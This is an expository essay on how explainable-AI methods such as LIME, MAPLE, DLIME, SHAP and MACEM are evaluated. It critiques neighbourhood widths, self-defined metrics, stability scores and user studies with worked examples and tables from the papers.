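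Even the constant explanation might do well. It matches the model at x and has no slopes, so its error is about 0.1 × ‖v‖. On Housing it would beat MAPLE's 0.206 unless ‖v‖, the combined length of the model's slopes, were more than about 2. In a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised features and an output variance of at most one, that length cannot exceed 1. Real features are correlated and support vector models are curved, so the constant might not have beaten MAPLE. The MAPLE paper does not include this control, which would have been easy to add and would have shown whether either explainer's slopes improved on a constant.

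In the 2019 figures, LIME is also ahead on Communities and Music, where MAPLE had been slightly ahead with the support vector model. LIME's lead on Music is within the reported standard errors, but its lead on Communities is several times larger than them. The metric, the value of σ and the dataset are the same as in 2018, but the black box is now a neural network. The two papers may also have run LIME differently, so the change of model may not be the only cause of the reversal.

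### A wider neighbourhood changes the winner

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar repeated the support vector experiment with σ = 0.25. MAPLE was significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red, and LIME was significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features. MAPLE's lead shrank from 7–1 to 4–3, with no significant difference on Day.

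They argued that σ = 0.25 is too wide to count as local, at least with many features. After standardisation, the median feature has a range of about six. In one dimension, 95% of nearby inputs fall in an interval about 4σ wide, which for σ = 0.25 is a sixth of that range. With more features, at least one is more likely to fall outside its interval, so the neighbourhood grows. They added that nearest-neighbour methods often use a small, fixed number of neighbours, which suggests that a local region should be small.

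The first part of this is reasonable, since an explanation of one loan decision should not have to cover a sixth of all incomes. The part about dimensions is weaker. With 102 features, the chance that at least one falls outside its 95% interval is over 99%, but this is equally true at σ = 0.1, because the interval shrinks along with σ. The distance from x to a nearby input does grow with the number of features, but the distance between rows of data grows at the same rate. At σ = 0.25, a nearby input lies about 2.5 units from x on Communities and about 0.8 on Housing. If the features were uncorrelated, two random rows would be about 14 units apart on Communities and 4.7 on Housing, so the nearby input is about 18% of that distance away on both. Few real rows would lie that close to x in 100 dimensions, so by the standard of nearest-neighbour methods, the neighbourhood on Communities may be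 too small rather than too large. Correlation between the features would bring some rows closer, but the paper does not report how many fall inside the neighbourhood.

The paper also gives little support for 0.1, calling it a reasonable choice for data with variance one. Whether it is reasonable depends on what the user wants to know. If the number of missed payments has a standard deviation of 1.2 among the bank's applicants, σ = 0.1 means changes of about an eighth of a missed payment, which no applicant can make. A user who asks what would have happened with one fewer missed payment needs an explanation that is accurate about 0.8 standard deviations away, and even σ = 0.25 is too narrow for that.

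LIME's better results at the larger width are expected because its default samples come from across the whole range of the data. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured the fidelity of LIME's surrogate within circles of growing radius around three explained inputs in a simple two-dimensional dataset, and found it significantly worse in the small circles than in the large ones. A test at σ = 0.1 therefore scores LIME on a much smaller region than the one it was fitted to. Narrowing LIME's kernel to match does not easily fix this, since *s-LIME* (2022) found that a width of 0.1 turned LIME's coefficients to zero.

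### One curve, two best lines

A function of one variable shows the same effect without any sampling noise. Take f(x) = x³ − 3x as the black box and explain it at x = 0, where its output is 0. Two explainers each offer a straight line through that point:

- Line A has a slope of −3. It is the tangent, the line that matches f best in the immediate vicinity of 0.
- Line B has a slope of 2.4. It is the least-squares line for all x between −3 and 3.

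The slope of B is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². On that interval the average of x⁴ is 16.2 and the average of x² is 3, so the slope is (16.2 − 3 × 3)/3 = 2.4.

A user would conclude from line A that raising x lowers the output, and from line B that raising x increases it. Each conclusion is correct for some changes in x. Raising x from 0 to 1 takes the output from 0 to −2, while raising it from 0 to 3 takes the output from 0 to 18.

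Now score them. The error of line A is x³ and the error of line B is x³ − 5.4x. The table gives the root mean square errors, averaged evenly over each interval, and adds the constant explanation:

| Explanation | At x = 0 only | From −1 to 1 | From −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, slope −3 | 0 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
| Line B, slope 2.4 | 0 | 2.78 | 4.1 |
| Constant, slope 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 5.8 |

All three get a perfect score on the point metric. Line A wins easily on the narrow interval and line B wins on the wide one, with B overtaking A once the interval extends about 2.1 on either side of 0. An evaluator who reports only one interval therefore determines the winner by choosing that interval, and the reader can't tell this from the score. The constant comes second on both intervals, so losing to a constant shows only that an explainer is bad in that neighbourhood.

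Both lines work as designed, so it would be wrong to conclude from the narrow test that B's explainer is defective, or from the wide test that A's is. More samples, more trials or a stricter significance test would not help, because neither line has any random error.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved a general version of this. They first showed that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the black box with a simple function in some neighbourhood and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. They then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve over all inputs, then however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the cubic between −3 and 3, d is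 6.75, because every straight line misses by at least that much somewhere. Line A misses by 27 at the ends of the interval and line B by 10.8. If the black box is a straight line, d is zero and the same explanation can be best everywhere.

The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood to contain an input where the explanation fails. That neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about, so the theorem alone doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one explainer had lower error at every width that a user could plausibly want, the evaluator's choice among those widths wouldn't change the winner. The MAPLE results are more worrying than the theorem because the winner on two datasets, Communities and Music, changed between two widths that both seem defensible. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. *GLIME* (2023), which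 proposes another variant of LIME, similarly concludes that the sampling distribution should depend on the radius that the user wants explained.

### Testing at several widths

Evaluators can partly address this by reporting results for a range of neighbourhood sizes. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared their explainer, HF-LIME, with LIME and with LEMON, a LIME variant that samples directly from the neighbourhood of x instead of reweighting distant samples. They used five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths from 0.1 to 4.0, including LIME's default, which they say is too wide to be local. For each explained input, they drew 50,000 nearby points and computed the RMSE between the surrogate and the black box. HF-LIME's error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's, and the differences were significant in one-tailed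 paired t-tests.

Including LEMON as a baseline makes this comparison more informative than the one between MAPLE and LIME. HF-LIME uses LEMON's sampling method but replaces the straight line with a piecewise linear function. LEMON's own error was 47% lower than LIME's, so a large part of HF-LIME's gain over LIME comes from better sampling that already existed. The 32% is a better estimate of what the new surrogate adds. However, that gain comes from allowing a more flexible function, and RMSE does not penalize the extra complexity.

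Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME has the lowest error across all datasets, models and widths, but their table has exceptions. With the neural network, LEMON has lower error on the Wine data at width 0.1 (0.007 against 0.008) and on the Breast Cancer data at the default width (0.228 against 0.287). These exceptions are small and the result is otherwise fairly consistent, but readers can find them only because the table gives each width separately. However, the test points come from the same kind of distribution that HF-LIME and LEMON sample for their own fits, whereas LIME has to approximate it by reweighting its samples. Testing six widths changes the size of the neighbourhood but not its shape, which the new explainer defines.

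## The metrics that authors define for their own explainers

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar defined the causal local explanation metric and then used it to show that MAPLE beats LIME. Such a metric could favor the new explainer, because the people who choose it know what their explainer does well. Dieber and Kirrane list several other baseline comparisons from 2016 to 2019. Some used a standard formula and one used a rival's test, but the authors always chose what to measure. The new explainer could have lost much more easily in some of these comparisons than in others.

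### Overlap between repeated runs

LIME's lists of features can change from run to run because its samples are random. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) proposed a version for medical diagnosis without the random sampling. It first groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. To explain the prediction for a new patient, DLIME finds the most similar patient in the training data, takes everyone in that patient's cluster, and fits a linear regression to the black box's predictions for them.

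Zafar and Khan measured stability with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

J(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

They report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, so lower is better. Suppose the bank's model has a dozen inputs instead of four, and LIME runs twice on the refused applicant:

- Run 1 lists missed payments, debt, income, years in the job and age.
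- Run 2 lists missed payments, debt, income, savings and loan size.

The two lists share three features and contain seven distinct features in total, so J is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the distance is 0.57. An explainer that always returns the same five inputs, such as the application number, would produce identical lists every time, so J would be 1 and the distance 0. If the model ignores all five inputs, this explainer still scores better than LIME, even though its lists contain no information about the model.

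For the experiment, Zafar and Khan trained a random forest and a small neural network on each of three public medical datasets. They picked one test patient at random and ran both explainers ten times. These are the average Jaccard distances:

| Dataset | Black box | LIME | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 9.43% | 0 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 57.95% | 0 |
| Liver patients | Random forest | 17.87% | 0 |
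| Liver patients | Neural network | 55.00% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Random forest | 16.46% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Neural network | 39.04% | 0 |

The zeros in the last column were certain before the experiment, because a deterministic procedure returns the same output for the same input. LIME would also score zero with a fixed seed. Zafar and Khan concede this in their longer journal paper, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), but argue that unrealistic samples can also mislead the explanation. That may be true, but it concerns faithfulness, which the Jaccard distance does not measure.

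The LIME column is more informative because it shows that LIME's default settings can produce quite different lists for the same patient, at least for these neural networks. But each figure comes from a single patient, and the metric ignores the weights. If LIME swaps its fifth feature for one with almost the same weight, the distance rises as much as if it had dropped the most important feature. The distance doesn't rise if a feature stays on the list but its sign flips. Bora, Veldhuis and colleagues (2024) looked at signs and ranks instead in *SLICE*, a later variant of LIME for images. In one photograph of a cat, LIME marked some superpixels as evidence for the predicted class in one run and against it in another, whereas SLICE's signs never changed.

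DLIME's method also has a weakness that the stability score does not measure. Zafar and Khan divide each of the three datasets into two clusters. As the text describes the method, the regression does not weight patients by their similarity to the explained patient, so everyone in a cluster gets the same coefficients. DLIME would then have only two explanations for all the patients in a dataset, and these would hardly be local. The algorithm printed in the paper instead fits the regression to the patients' distances from the explained patient, and the black box is not among its inputs. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but an explainer that followed the printed version exactly would provide no information about the model and would still score 0 in every row.

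Measuring stability across similar inputs instead of repeated runs does not close this gap. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the sensitivity of an explanation Φ as the largest change in it when the input x moves by at most r:

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

They point out that the best possible score goes to a constant explanation, one that is the same for every input.

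### How closely local surrogates fit the black box

Hu, Chen and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted to explain a model's behaviour over all its inputs. In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018), they divided the inputs into regions and fitted one linear surrogate in each. K-LIME, an earlier method from the software company H2O, does the same with K-means clustering, which groups rows with similar inputs without using the black box's predictions.

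LIME-SUP uses the predictions to form the regions. It grows a tree, and at each step it tries different ways to split the data in two, fits a linear model to each side, and keeps the split with the smallest error. It stops splitting a region when one linear model fits it well. A second version, LIME-SUP-D, looks for places where the black box's slopes change.

The main metric is R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogates reproduce on held-out data. Hu and colleagues tried three kinds of K-means. These are the results for the main version of LIME-SUP and the best version of K-LIME:

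| Data | K-LIME (best of three) | LIME-SUP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.679 | 0.831 |
| Personal loans and credit lines | 0.588 | 0.754 |
| Home loans | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Hu and colleagues strengthened the comparison by writing their own K-LIME with the same number of regions and the same kind of regression as LIME-SUP, so the result isolates the effect of how each method forms its regions. The MAPLE paper lacked such a control because it left out SILO.

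But LIME-SUP was very likely to win on R², because it chooses its regions to reduce the squared error of linear models, and R² is a rescaled squared error. K-LIME chooses its regions without using the output on which R² is calculated. Because the test data were held out, LIME-SUP could still have lost by overfitting, but this was unlikely in the simulation, with 25,000 training rows and only eight regions. The simulation also put K-LIME at a disadvantage because the inputs were independent normal variables, which form no clusters. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that clustering such data is not meaningful.

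They also compared the two methods within K-LIME's clusters and found it "rather startling" that LIME-SUP had the lower error in all of them. This is less surprising given that K-LIME has a single linear function in each cluster, while LIME-SUP can use parts of up to eight linear functions there.

The simulation contains better evidence than the R² values, because Hu and colleagues had written the formula that generated the data:

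log-odds = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5(x₂ − 1)₊ − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

where (x₂ − 1)₊ is zero until x₂ reaches 1. The slope for x₁ should therefore be 0.5 everywhere, and the slope for x₂ should be 0 below 1 and 1.5 above it. The black box had learned this formula fairly well. LIME-SUP's eight surrogates had slopes of about 0.5 for x₁ and slopes close to either 0 or 1.5 for x₂. K-LIME's slopes for x₁ were also roughly constant, but its other slopes had no clear relation to the formula. This checks the coefficients that a user would read, which R² does not. Neither of the loan datasets allows the same check.

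### Closeness to Shapley values

A year before they introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presented an early version called expectation Shapley values, or ES values. Their case for it is mostly mathematical. They set three conditions for dividing a prediction among features:

- The shares, together with a base value, add up to the prediction.
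- Two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares.
- If a feature adds at least as much to the output of one model as to that of another, in every combination, its share in the first model is at least as large.

Only Shapley values meet all three. Lundberg and Lee then showed that a LIME-style regression produces exactly these values if it weights a sample that keeps k of the M features by

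π = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. For the loan applicant with four features, a sample that changes one feature gets a weight of 0.25, one that changes two gets 0.125, and one that changes three gets 0.25 again. LIME's default weights for the same samples are 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26. The Shapley weights rise again far from the applicant, so a sample that has almost nothing in common with the applicant counts as much as a close neighbour.

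To test the idea, they explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of its 100. They estimated each feature's effect with the new regression, with the older method of sampling random feature orders, and with LIME's public code. They repeated every estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread.

With the same number of queries to the model, the regression came much closer to the correct Shapley values than the older sampling method did. This is a fair test of efficiency because both methods estimate the same quantity and either could have needed fewer queries. LIME's estimates differed noticeably in size from the Shapley values on the sparse tree, and some had the opposite sign on the dense tree.

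The difference from LIME has a different meaning, because LIME does not estimate Shapley values. The two methods can give a feature opposite signs even when both calculations are correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bank's model considers only whether an applicant has a high income and a long time in the job. For an applicant with both, the long job raises the output by 0.10, but if the income were not high, it would lower the output by 0.15. The Shapley value of the long job is the average over the two orders in which the features can be added, (0.10 − 0.15)/2 = −0.025. A LIME-style regression could instead be fitted to the four combinations of the two features, with a sample's weight multiplied by 0.4 for each feature it lacks. The effect with a high income then has a weight of 1 and the effect without it has a weight of 0.4, so the coefficient is (0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15)/1.4,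 or about +0.03.

Under a metric that measures distance from the Shapley value, LIME's answer here would count as an error. Whether it is one depends on two things: if the user accepts the three conditions, and if the question concerns small departures from the real applicant or all combinations equally. The experiment cannot settle either point, but it does show that the choice of kernel matters in practice, which is the more modest claim Lundberg and Lee make for it.

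### Outside the contest with LIME

Some explainers point to training examples instead of features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a statistical technique to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes an alternative that treats two examples as similar if they would shift the model's parameters in similar directions. Both methods need the model's gradients, so they are not strictly model-agnostic, although Dieber and Kirrane include them in their list.

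Khanna and colleagues used one of Koh and Liang's own tests. They took 4,137 training emails labelled as spam or not spam, kept 500 as a clean set, and flipped the labels of 20% of the rest. Each method then picked emails for a simulated curator, who checked the labels and corrected any that were wrong. The two measures were the share of flipped labels fixed and the retrained classifier's accuracy on unseen emails. Fisher kernels did better than influence functions and random picking on both measures as the number of checked emails grew.

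This result is more convincing than a win on one's own metric, because the rival method's developers designed the task and the correct answer depends on which emails had their labels flipped, not on either method's definition of a good explanation. However, the methods used different information. Khanna and colleagues looked for training emails responsible for mistakes on the clean set, while the influence-function baseline ranked each email by its influence on its own prediction. All methods had the clean emails for training, but only the new one used them to direct its search. The task also measures how well a method finds bad labels, which helps whoever maintains the spam filter but is not quite the same as explaining why it blocked a particular email.

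Dieber and Kirrane list two further comparisons, which show how much the choice of comparator can vary. SoundLIME, which adapts LIME to music, was compared with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neural network's prediction back through its layers to the input words, was compared with two much weaker baselines. One was TF-IDF, which weights a word by how frequent it is in a document and how rare it is elsewhere, and the other gave every word the same weight. Neither baseline uses the model's prediction, so beating them shows that an explainer gains something from the model, but it is little evidence of whether another explainer would have gained more.

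### When the metric and the explainer embody the same idea

DLIME removes randomness and outperforms its baseline on a metric of randomness. Similarly, LIME-SUP outperforms its baseline on squared error, which is the quantity it minimizes. These comparisons mainly confirm that each method does what it was designed to do. They provide little evidence that either is a better explainer overall, because anyone who doubts the design choice has the same reason to doubt the metric.

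Yeh and colleagues give this objection a mathematical form. Their infidelity metric changes the input by a random amount I and compares the change in output that the explanation implies with the actual change:

INFD = E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Unlike the causal local explanation metric, it scores changes in the output and not the output itself. They proved that several existing explainers are each the best possible one under this metric for some choice of I:

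| Change to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change in one feature | The gradient |
| Removal of one feature | Occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it |
| Removal of random sets of features, with Lundberg and Lee's weights | Shapley values |

For the last two, the best explanation has to be multiplied by the input to give the familiar scores. The choice of I therefore determines which explanation scores best, much as the choice of interval did for the two lines through the cubic. Yeh and colleagues also chose new kinds of change, derived the explanations that minimise infidelity for them, and reported that these outperform existing explainers. When infidelity is measured with the same kind of change, these explanations could do worse than existing ones only through estimation error. Yeh and colleagues also ran experiments with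 people, in which their explanations could have done worse.

A comparison is stronger evidence when the new explainer could easily have lost it. DLIME could have scored above zero only if its code had a bug. LIME-SUP was very likely to win, but the size of its lead was still worth measuring. From the small lead on home loans, a bank could conclude that the choice of method hardly matters for that data. In contrast, Lundberg and Lee's regression could have been no more efficient than the older sampling method, and Fisher kernels could have found fewer wrong labels than influence functions.

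Authors can fairly argue that a method built to repair one fault has to be tested on that fault. If DLIME's explanations had still varied between runs, it would have failed at its purpose. Getting two different explanations for the same patient is a problem for a doctor, and the Jaccard distances show how often LIME's lists change. A self-defined metric can also be a good one, since someone had to define every metric now in use.

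This reply works only if the authors also report other properties, because fixing one problem can make another worse. An explainer that always gives the same explanation is perfectly stable but useless. Zafar and Khan's 2019 paper reported no measure of faithfulness, so readers could not tell whether DLIME had sacrificed faithfulness for stability. Their 2021 paper partly fixes this. It measures stability over whole test sets and adds a quality score on 12 datasets, six of them synthetic. The score is the cosine similarity between an explanation and the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the data, so it equals 1 when the two lists of weights are proportional.

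Zafar and Khan needed the second metric, quality, even to compare versions of DLIME. They tested four versions, with different surrogates and ways of choosing neighbours, but all four are deterministic and so scored the same on stability. On quality, the main version or its tree-based variant matched or beat LIME on almost all the datasets. LIME was significantly better on one, which makes the rest of the comparison easier to believe. The quality score is still biased towards explanations that barely change from one input to the next, such as DLIME's, because a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every input. Zafar and Khan accept that such metrics can't settle which explanation is more accurate when DLIME and LIME disagree, and they suggest user studies for that.

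Yeh and colleagues address the trade-off more directly by reporting sensitivity and infidelity together. They smoothed existing explanations by averaging them over nearby inputs, and in most cases moderate smoothing improved both scores. Too much smoothing would produce the constant explanation, which would score badly on infidelity. More recently, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also paired the two properties, naming low fidelity and instability as the two core reasons LIME is unreliable. Their method, *Tilia*, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree.

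### Forty-one groups of metrics

Authors who want to report more than one property can now choose from many metrics. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed metrics that need no human participants. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Each group averages nearly nine publications, so many metrics that look new are probably variations on older ones. Earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 individual metrics.

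The review classifies the metrics by the type of explanation they can score, how far the evaluation depends on context, and the property they are meant to capture. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven such properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. LIME-SUP's R² would come under fidelity, for example, and Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity under continuity. An author who reports a single metric has usually left most of these properties unmeasured, and the scheme makes those omissions easy to see.

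Having more metrics to choose from also makes it easier to find one on which a new explainer wins. If two explainers are equally good and each metric is an independent coin toss between them, the new one will win on at least one of five metrics 97% of the time. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the field has no standard evaluation protocol and no consensus on which metrics are appropriate, so authors don't have to report which metrics they tried and left out.

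## Interviews, surveys and expert ratings

Researchers can also evaluate explanations by asking people instead of using a metric, as Zafar and Khan suggested for DLIME. They usually recruit participants, show them explanations, ask questions, and then average the answers or sort them into categories.

Suppose the bank's analysts want to know whether loan officers prefer a new explainer to LIME. They could recruit 12 of the bank's own officers, who know lending but have little time, or 200 online workers, who are easy to find but have never decided a loan. If each participant sees only one explainer, a difference in ratings may come from differences between the two groups of people. If each sees both, the order may affect the ratings. Closed questions, such as "How clear is this explanation, from 1 to 7?", give numbers that the analysts can average. Open questions, such as "Why did the model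 refuse this applicant?", let people raise problems the analysts had not thought of, but someone has to code the answers. In the LIME paper's husky experiment, three evaluators coded the answers by deciding whether each student had named snow.

Dieber and Kirrane list three early papers that used a survey or interview to support an explainer. Participants were asked for very different things in each.

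### A survey with right and wrong answers

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) introduced BETA, which explains a whole classifier with a small set of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as women over 50, and inner rules assign labels within that group. The black box was a neural network that labelled people as depressed or healthy, and the data covered about 33,000 people.

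In the user study, 33 participants saw rules that approximated the network, produced either by BETA or by one of two existing methods, interpretable decision sets and Bayesian decision lists. They answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. Another 11 people answered the same questions with BETA rules that the researchers had rearranged around the features in each question.

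| Rules shown | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, rearranged for each question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

This is a comprehension test, which is better evidence than asking people whether they found the rules clear. But it only tests whether participants can work out what follows from the rules. With five groups, BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of cases, so someone who applied them perfectly would still mispredict the network's output for roughly one person in seven. Forward simulation would have tested participants' understanding of the network itself.

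The differences in accuracy are also small. If 11 people saw each set of rules, there were 55 answers per method, and the percentages correspond to about 52, 49 and 46 correct answers, which puts BETA three answers ahead of decision sets. Lakkaraju and Caruana report no significance test for accuracy or time. They compared BETA with LIME on fidelity, where LIME needed about 20 local regions to match the agreement that BETA reached with five. But they left LIME out of the user study, so it provides no evidence about whether people understand BETA's rules better than LIME's explanations.

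### Human attributions as the standard

In their 2017 paper on SHAP, Lundberg and Lee told online participants how a simple score worked and asked them to divide the credit for one result. In one task, a patient with a fever and a cough had a sickness score of 2. With only one of the symptoms the score would have been 5, and with neither, 0. In the other task, three men shared a prize equal to the highest of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. Thirty people did the sickness task and 52 did the prize task. In both tasks, the most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. In the prize task, they also agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT, an explanation method for neural networks.

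In the sickness task, whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other takes away 3, so each symptom has a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1. In the prize task, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

Using models that participants fully understood was a good idea, because they did not have to guess how a black box worked. But Lundberg and Lee asked people to share out credit, which is the problem that Shapley values were designed to solve. A LIME-style regression with the same weights as in the earlier example of income and time in the job gives both symptoms a coefficient of (−3 + 0.4 × 5)/1.4, or about −0.71. The sign is negative because losing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5. Someone who wants to know what will happen when the cough clears up needs the negative number, and participants might have preferred it if they had been asked that question. The result supports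 Shapley values as a definition of fair credit in two very small examples, but it does not show that SHAP's explanations of a complicated model are accurate or that people can use them.

### MACEM: two experts and three metrics

In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019), Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues used both styles of evaluation. Their explainer, MACEM, explains each prediction with a pertinent positive, which is a pared-down version of the input that still gets the same prediction, and a pertinent negative, which is a small change that leads to a different one. For one refused applicant in a public dataset of German loans, the pertinent positive showed that the model would have refused even someone with less credit card debt and no need for a co-applicant. The pertinent negative showed that it would have accepted the applicant if they had had more money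 in their checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

Paring down an input means moving its features towards "base values", which stand for the absence of anything notable. By default these are the median of a numerical feature and the most common value of a categorical one. A pertinent negative moves features away from them. To find it, MACEM searches for the change δ to the input x that minimises

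c · max{s₀(x + δ) − s₁(x + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where s₀ is the black box's score for the original class and s₁ is its highest score for any other class. The first term falls as another class overtakes the original one, up to a margin κ. The other two keep the change small and confined to a few features, and c and β set the balance. At the end, MACEM picks the smallest change among those that did alter the class.

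LIME produces neither kind of explanation, so Dhurandhar and colleagues built stand-ins from its weights. For a pertinent positive, they reset every feature with a negative weight to its base value. For a pertinent negative, they reset every feature with a positive weight. They then compared the two methods on five datasets, with a decision tree and a forest of 100 trees as black boxes, using three metrics that they had defined:

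- Correct classification is the share of pertinent positives that keep the original class, or of pertinent negatives that change it.
- Correct feature ranking is the correlation between an explainer's ranking of the features and a ranking by the black box's class probability after resetting them.
- Correct feature importance is the overlap between an explainer's top features and those of an ideal explanation.

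MACEM scored 100% on correct classification throughout, which the paper acknowledges is by design. LIME's stand-ins for pertinent negatives changed the class in between 9% and 49% of cases. Each stand-in is produced in a single step without checking the result, whereas MACEM queries the black box until it finds an answer that works. A fairer baseline would have reset features in order of their LIME weight until the class changed, and it too would have scored 100% whenever it returned an answer.

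The third metric has a worse problem, because the researchers graded MACEM against itself for some inputs. Nobody knows the ideal explanation, so they used suitable training examples close to the base values as substitutes. But when MACEM's own explanation was closer to the base values than the substitute, they used MACEM's as the standard. MACEM scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons.

The ranking metric is the fairest of the three, because it checks each ranking against the black box's response and either method could have scored higher. On this metric too, MACEM led in 19 of 20 comparisons. Its lead was narrow on the German loans (0.68 against 0.64 for pertinent positives on the tree) and wide on some of the astronomy data (0.81 against 0.53 for pertinent negatives on the tree). MACEM's own correlation was as low as 0.20 in one case, so its ranking could be better than the other method's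 and still be poor.

For the human evaluation, Dhurandhar and colleagues asked a finance expert to judge explanations for the German loans. A neuroscientist who studies smell judged explanations of a model that predicts whether a molecule smells pleasant. Both experts first looked at the decision trees and agreed that their features were sensible. They then marked each of 50 randomly chosen explanations as reasonable or not, without knowing which method had produced it. The counts only add up if there were 50 of each kind from each method. The table sets the experts' approval beside the correct-classification scores from the quantitative test:

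| Black box and kind of explanation | MACEM: correct class | MACEM: expert approved | LIME stand-in: correct class | LIME stand-in: expert approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, tree, positive | 100% | 82% | 96% | 68% |
| Loans, forest, positive | 100% | 88% | 90% | 54% |
| Smell, tree, positive | 100% | 86% | 79% | 68% |
| Smell, forest, positive | 100% | 82% | 74% | 64% |
| Loans, tree, negative | 100% | 78% | 10% | 30% |
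| Loans, forest, negative | 100% | 76% | 9% | 38% |
| Smell, tree, negative | 100% | 80% | 13% | 36% |
| Smell, forest, negative | 100% | 78% | 19% | 40% |

The experts preferred MACEM in every row, and they did not know which method produced each explanation, so loyalty to one method can't explain the preference. But their approval only loosely matched the black box's behavior, even though they had approved the tree beforehand. All of MACEM's pertinent negatives changed the model's prediction, yet the experts rejected more than a fifth of them. They approved LIME's pertinent negatives two to four times as often as those negatives changed the prediction. On the loan tree, only about five of LIME's 50 would be expected to change the class, but the finance expert accepted 15. The experts were apparently judging plausibility, that is, whether a change ought to matter to a sensible lender or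 to a person's nose.

Each field also had only one expert. Fifty judgements measure that person's taste fairly precisely, but a different finance expert might have applied a different standard. If a second expert had judged the same explanations, the researchers could at least have reported how often the two agreed. The researchers also constructed LIME's pertinent negatives themselves, so the widest gaps in the table are weak evidence about the explanations that LIME's users see.

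### Six people look at a LIME chart

Dieber and Kirrane studied whether people could understand LIME's display for tabular data, rather than evaluating an explainer of their own. They trained four models to predict whether it would rain the next day in Australia and interviewed six people, three men and three women, about LIME's output. Three knew some machine learning, but none had come across explainable AI.

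The display shows the model's probabilities for rain and no rain on the left, a bar chart of LIME's weights for the most important features in the centre, and a table of the day's measurements on the right. The bars are coloured by the outcome each feature supports. Participants received a short introduction to rain prediction and the models, but not to the display. They then saw one output and answered four questions about what they saw, which feature influenced the prediction and how, why the model made that prediction, and how well they could interpret the result, rated from 1 to 10.

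All six participants had trouble with the central chart, because its numbers did not seem to add up and it contained too much badly organised information. According to the paper's text, only one could say why the model had made its prediction, though the summary table seems to show two. The mean rating was 3.66.

The interviewer then explained each part of the display and the R² value below it, and showed a different output. The mean rating rose to 7.66. Four participants now read the charts correctly but still wondered where the model's probabilities came from, and two with a machine learning background understood the whole display. Four noticed that the R² values were low and therefore doubted the explanations, which is the intended use of R². Five of the six still called the central chart hard to interpret, three disliked the colours, and five wanted a legend, titles or a short explanation.

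These are the individual ratings:

| Participant | Knew machine learning | Sex | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Man | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | No | Woman | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | No | Man | 4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Yes | Man | 5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | No | Woman | 4 | 7.5 |
| 6 | Yes | Woman | 3 | 7 |

The paper's text gives a mean first rating of 4.0 for participants who knew machine learning and 3.33 for those who didn't, but its table shows that both groups averaged 3.67. Men averaged 4.0 and women 3.33, so the researchers probably grouped the ratings by the wrong column. The mean second rating given for participants who knew machine learning, 8.16, is correct. Correcting the error hardly affects the main result, but it removes the evidence that background knowledge helped people feel they understood the unexplained chart.

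All six ratings went up, which would happen less than 2% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The cause is less clear. Participants had already practised on one output, the second output was different, and they gave the ratings of their understanding to the person who had just explained it to them. The study also had no group that saw a second output without an explanation. But the answers to the open questions improved too, so politeness is unlikely to be the only reason the ratings rose.

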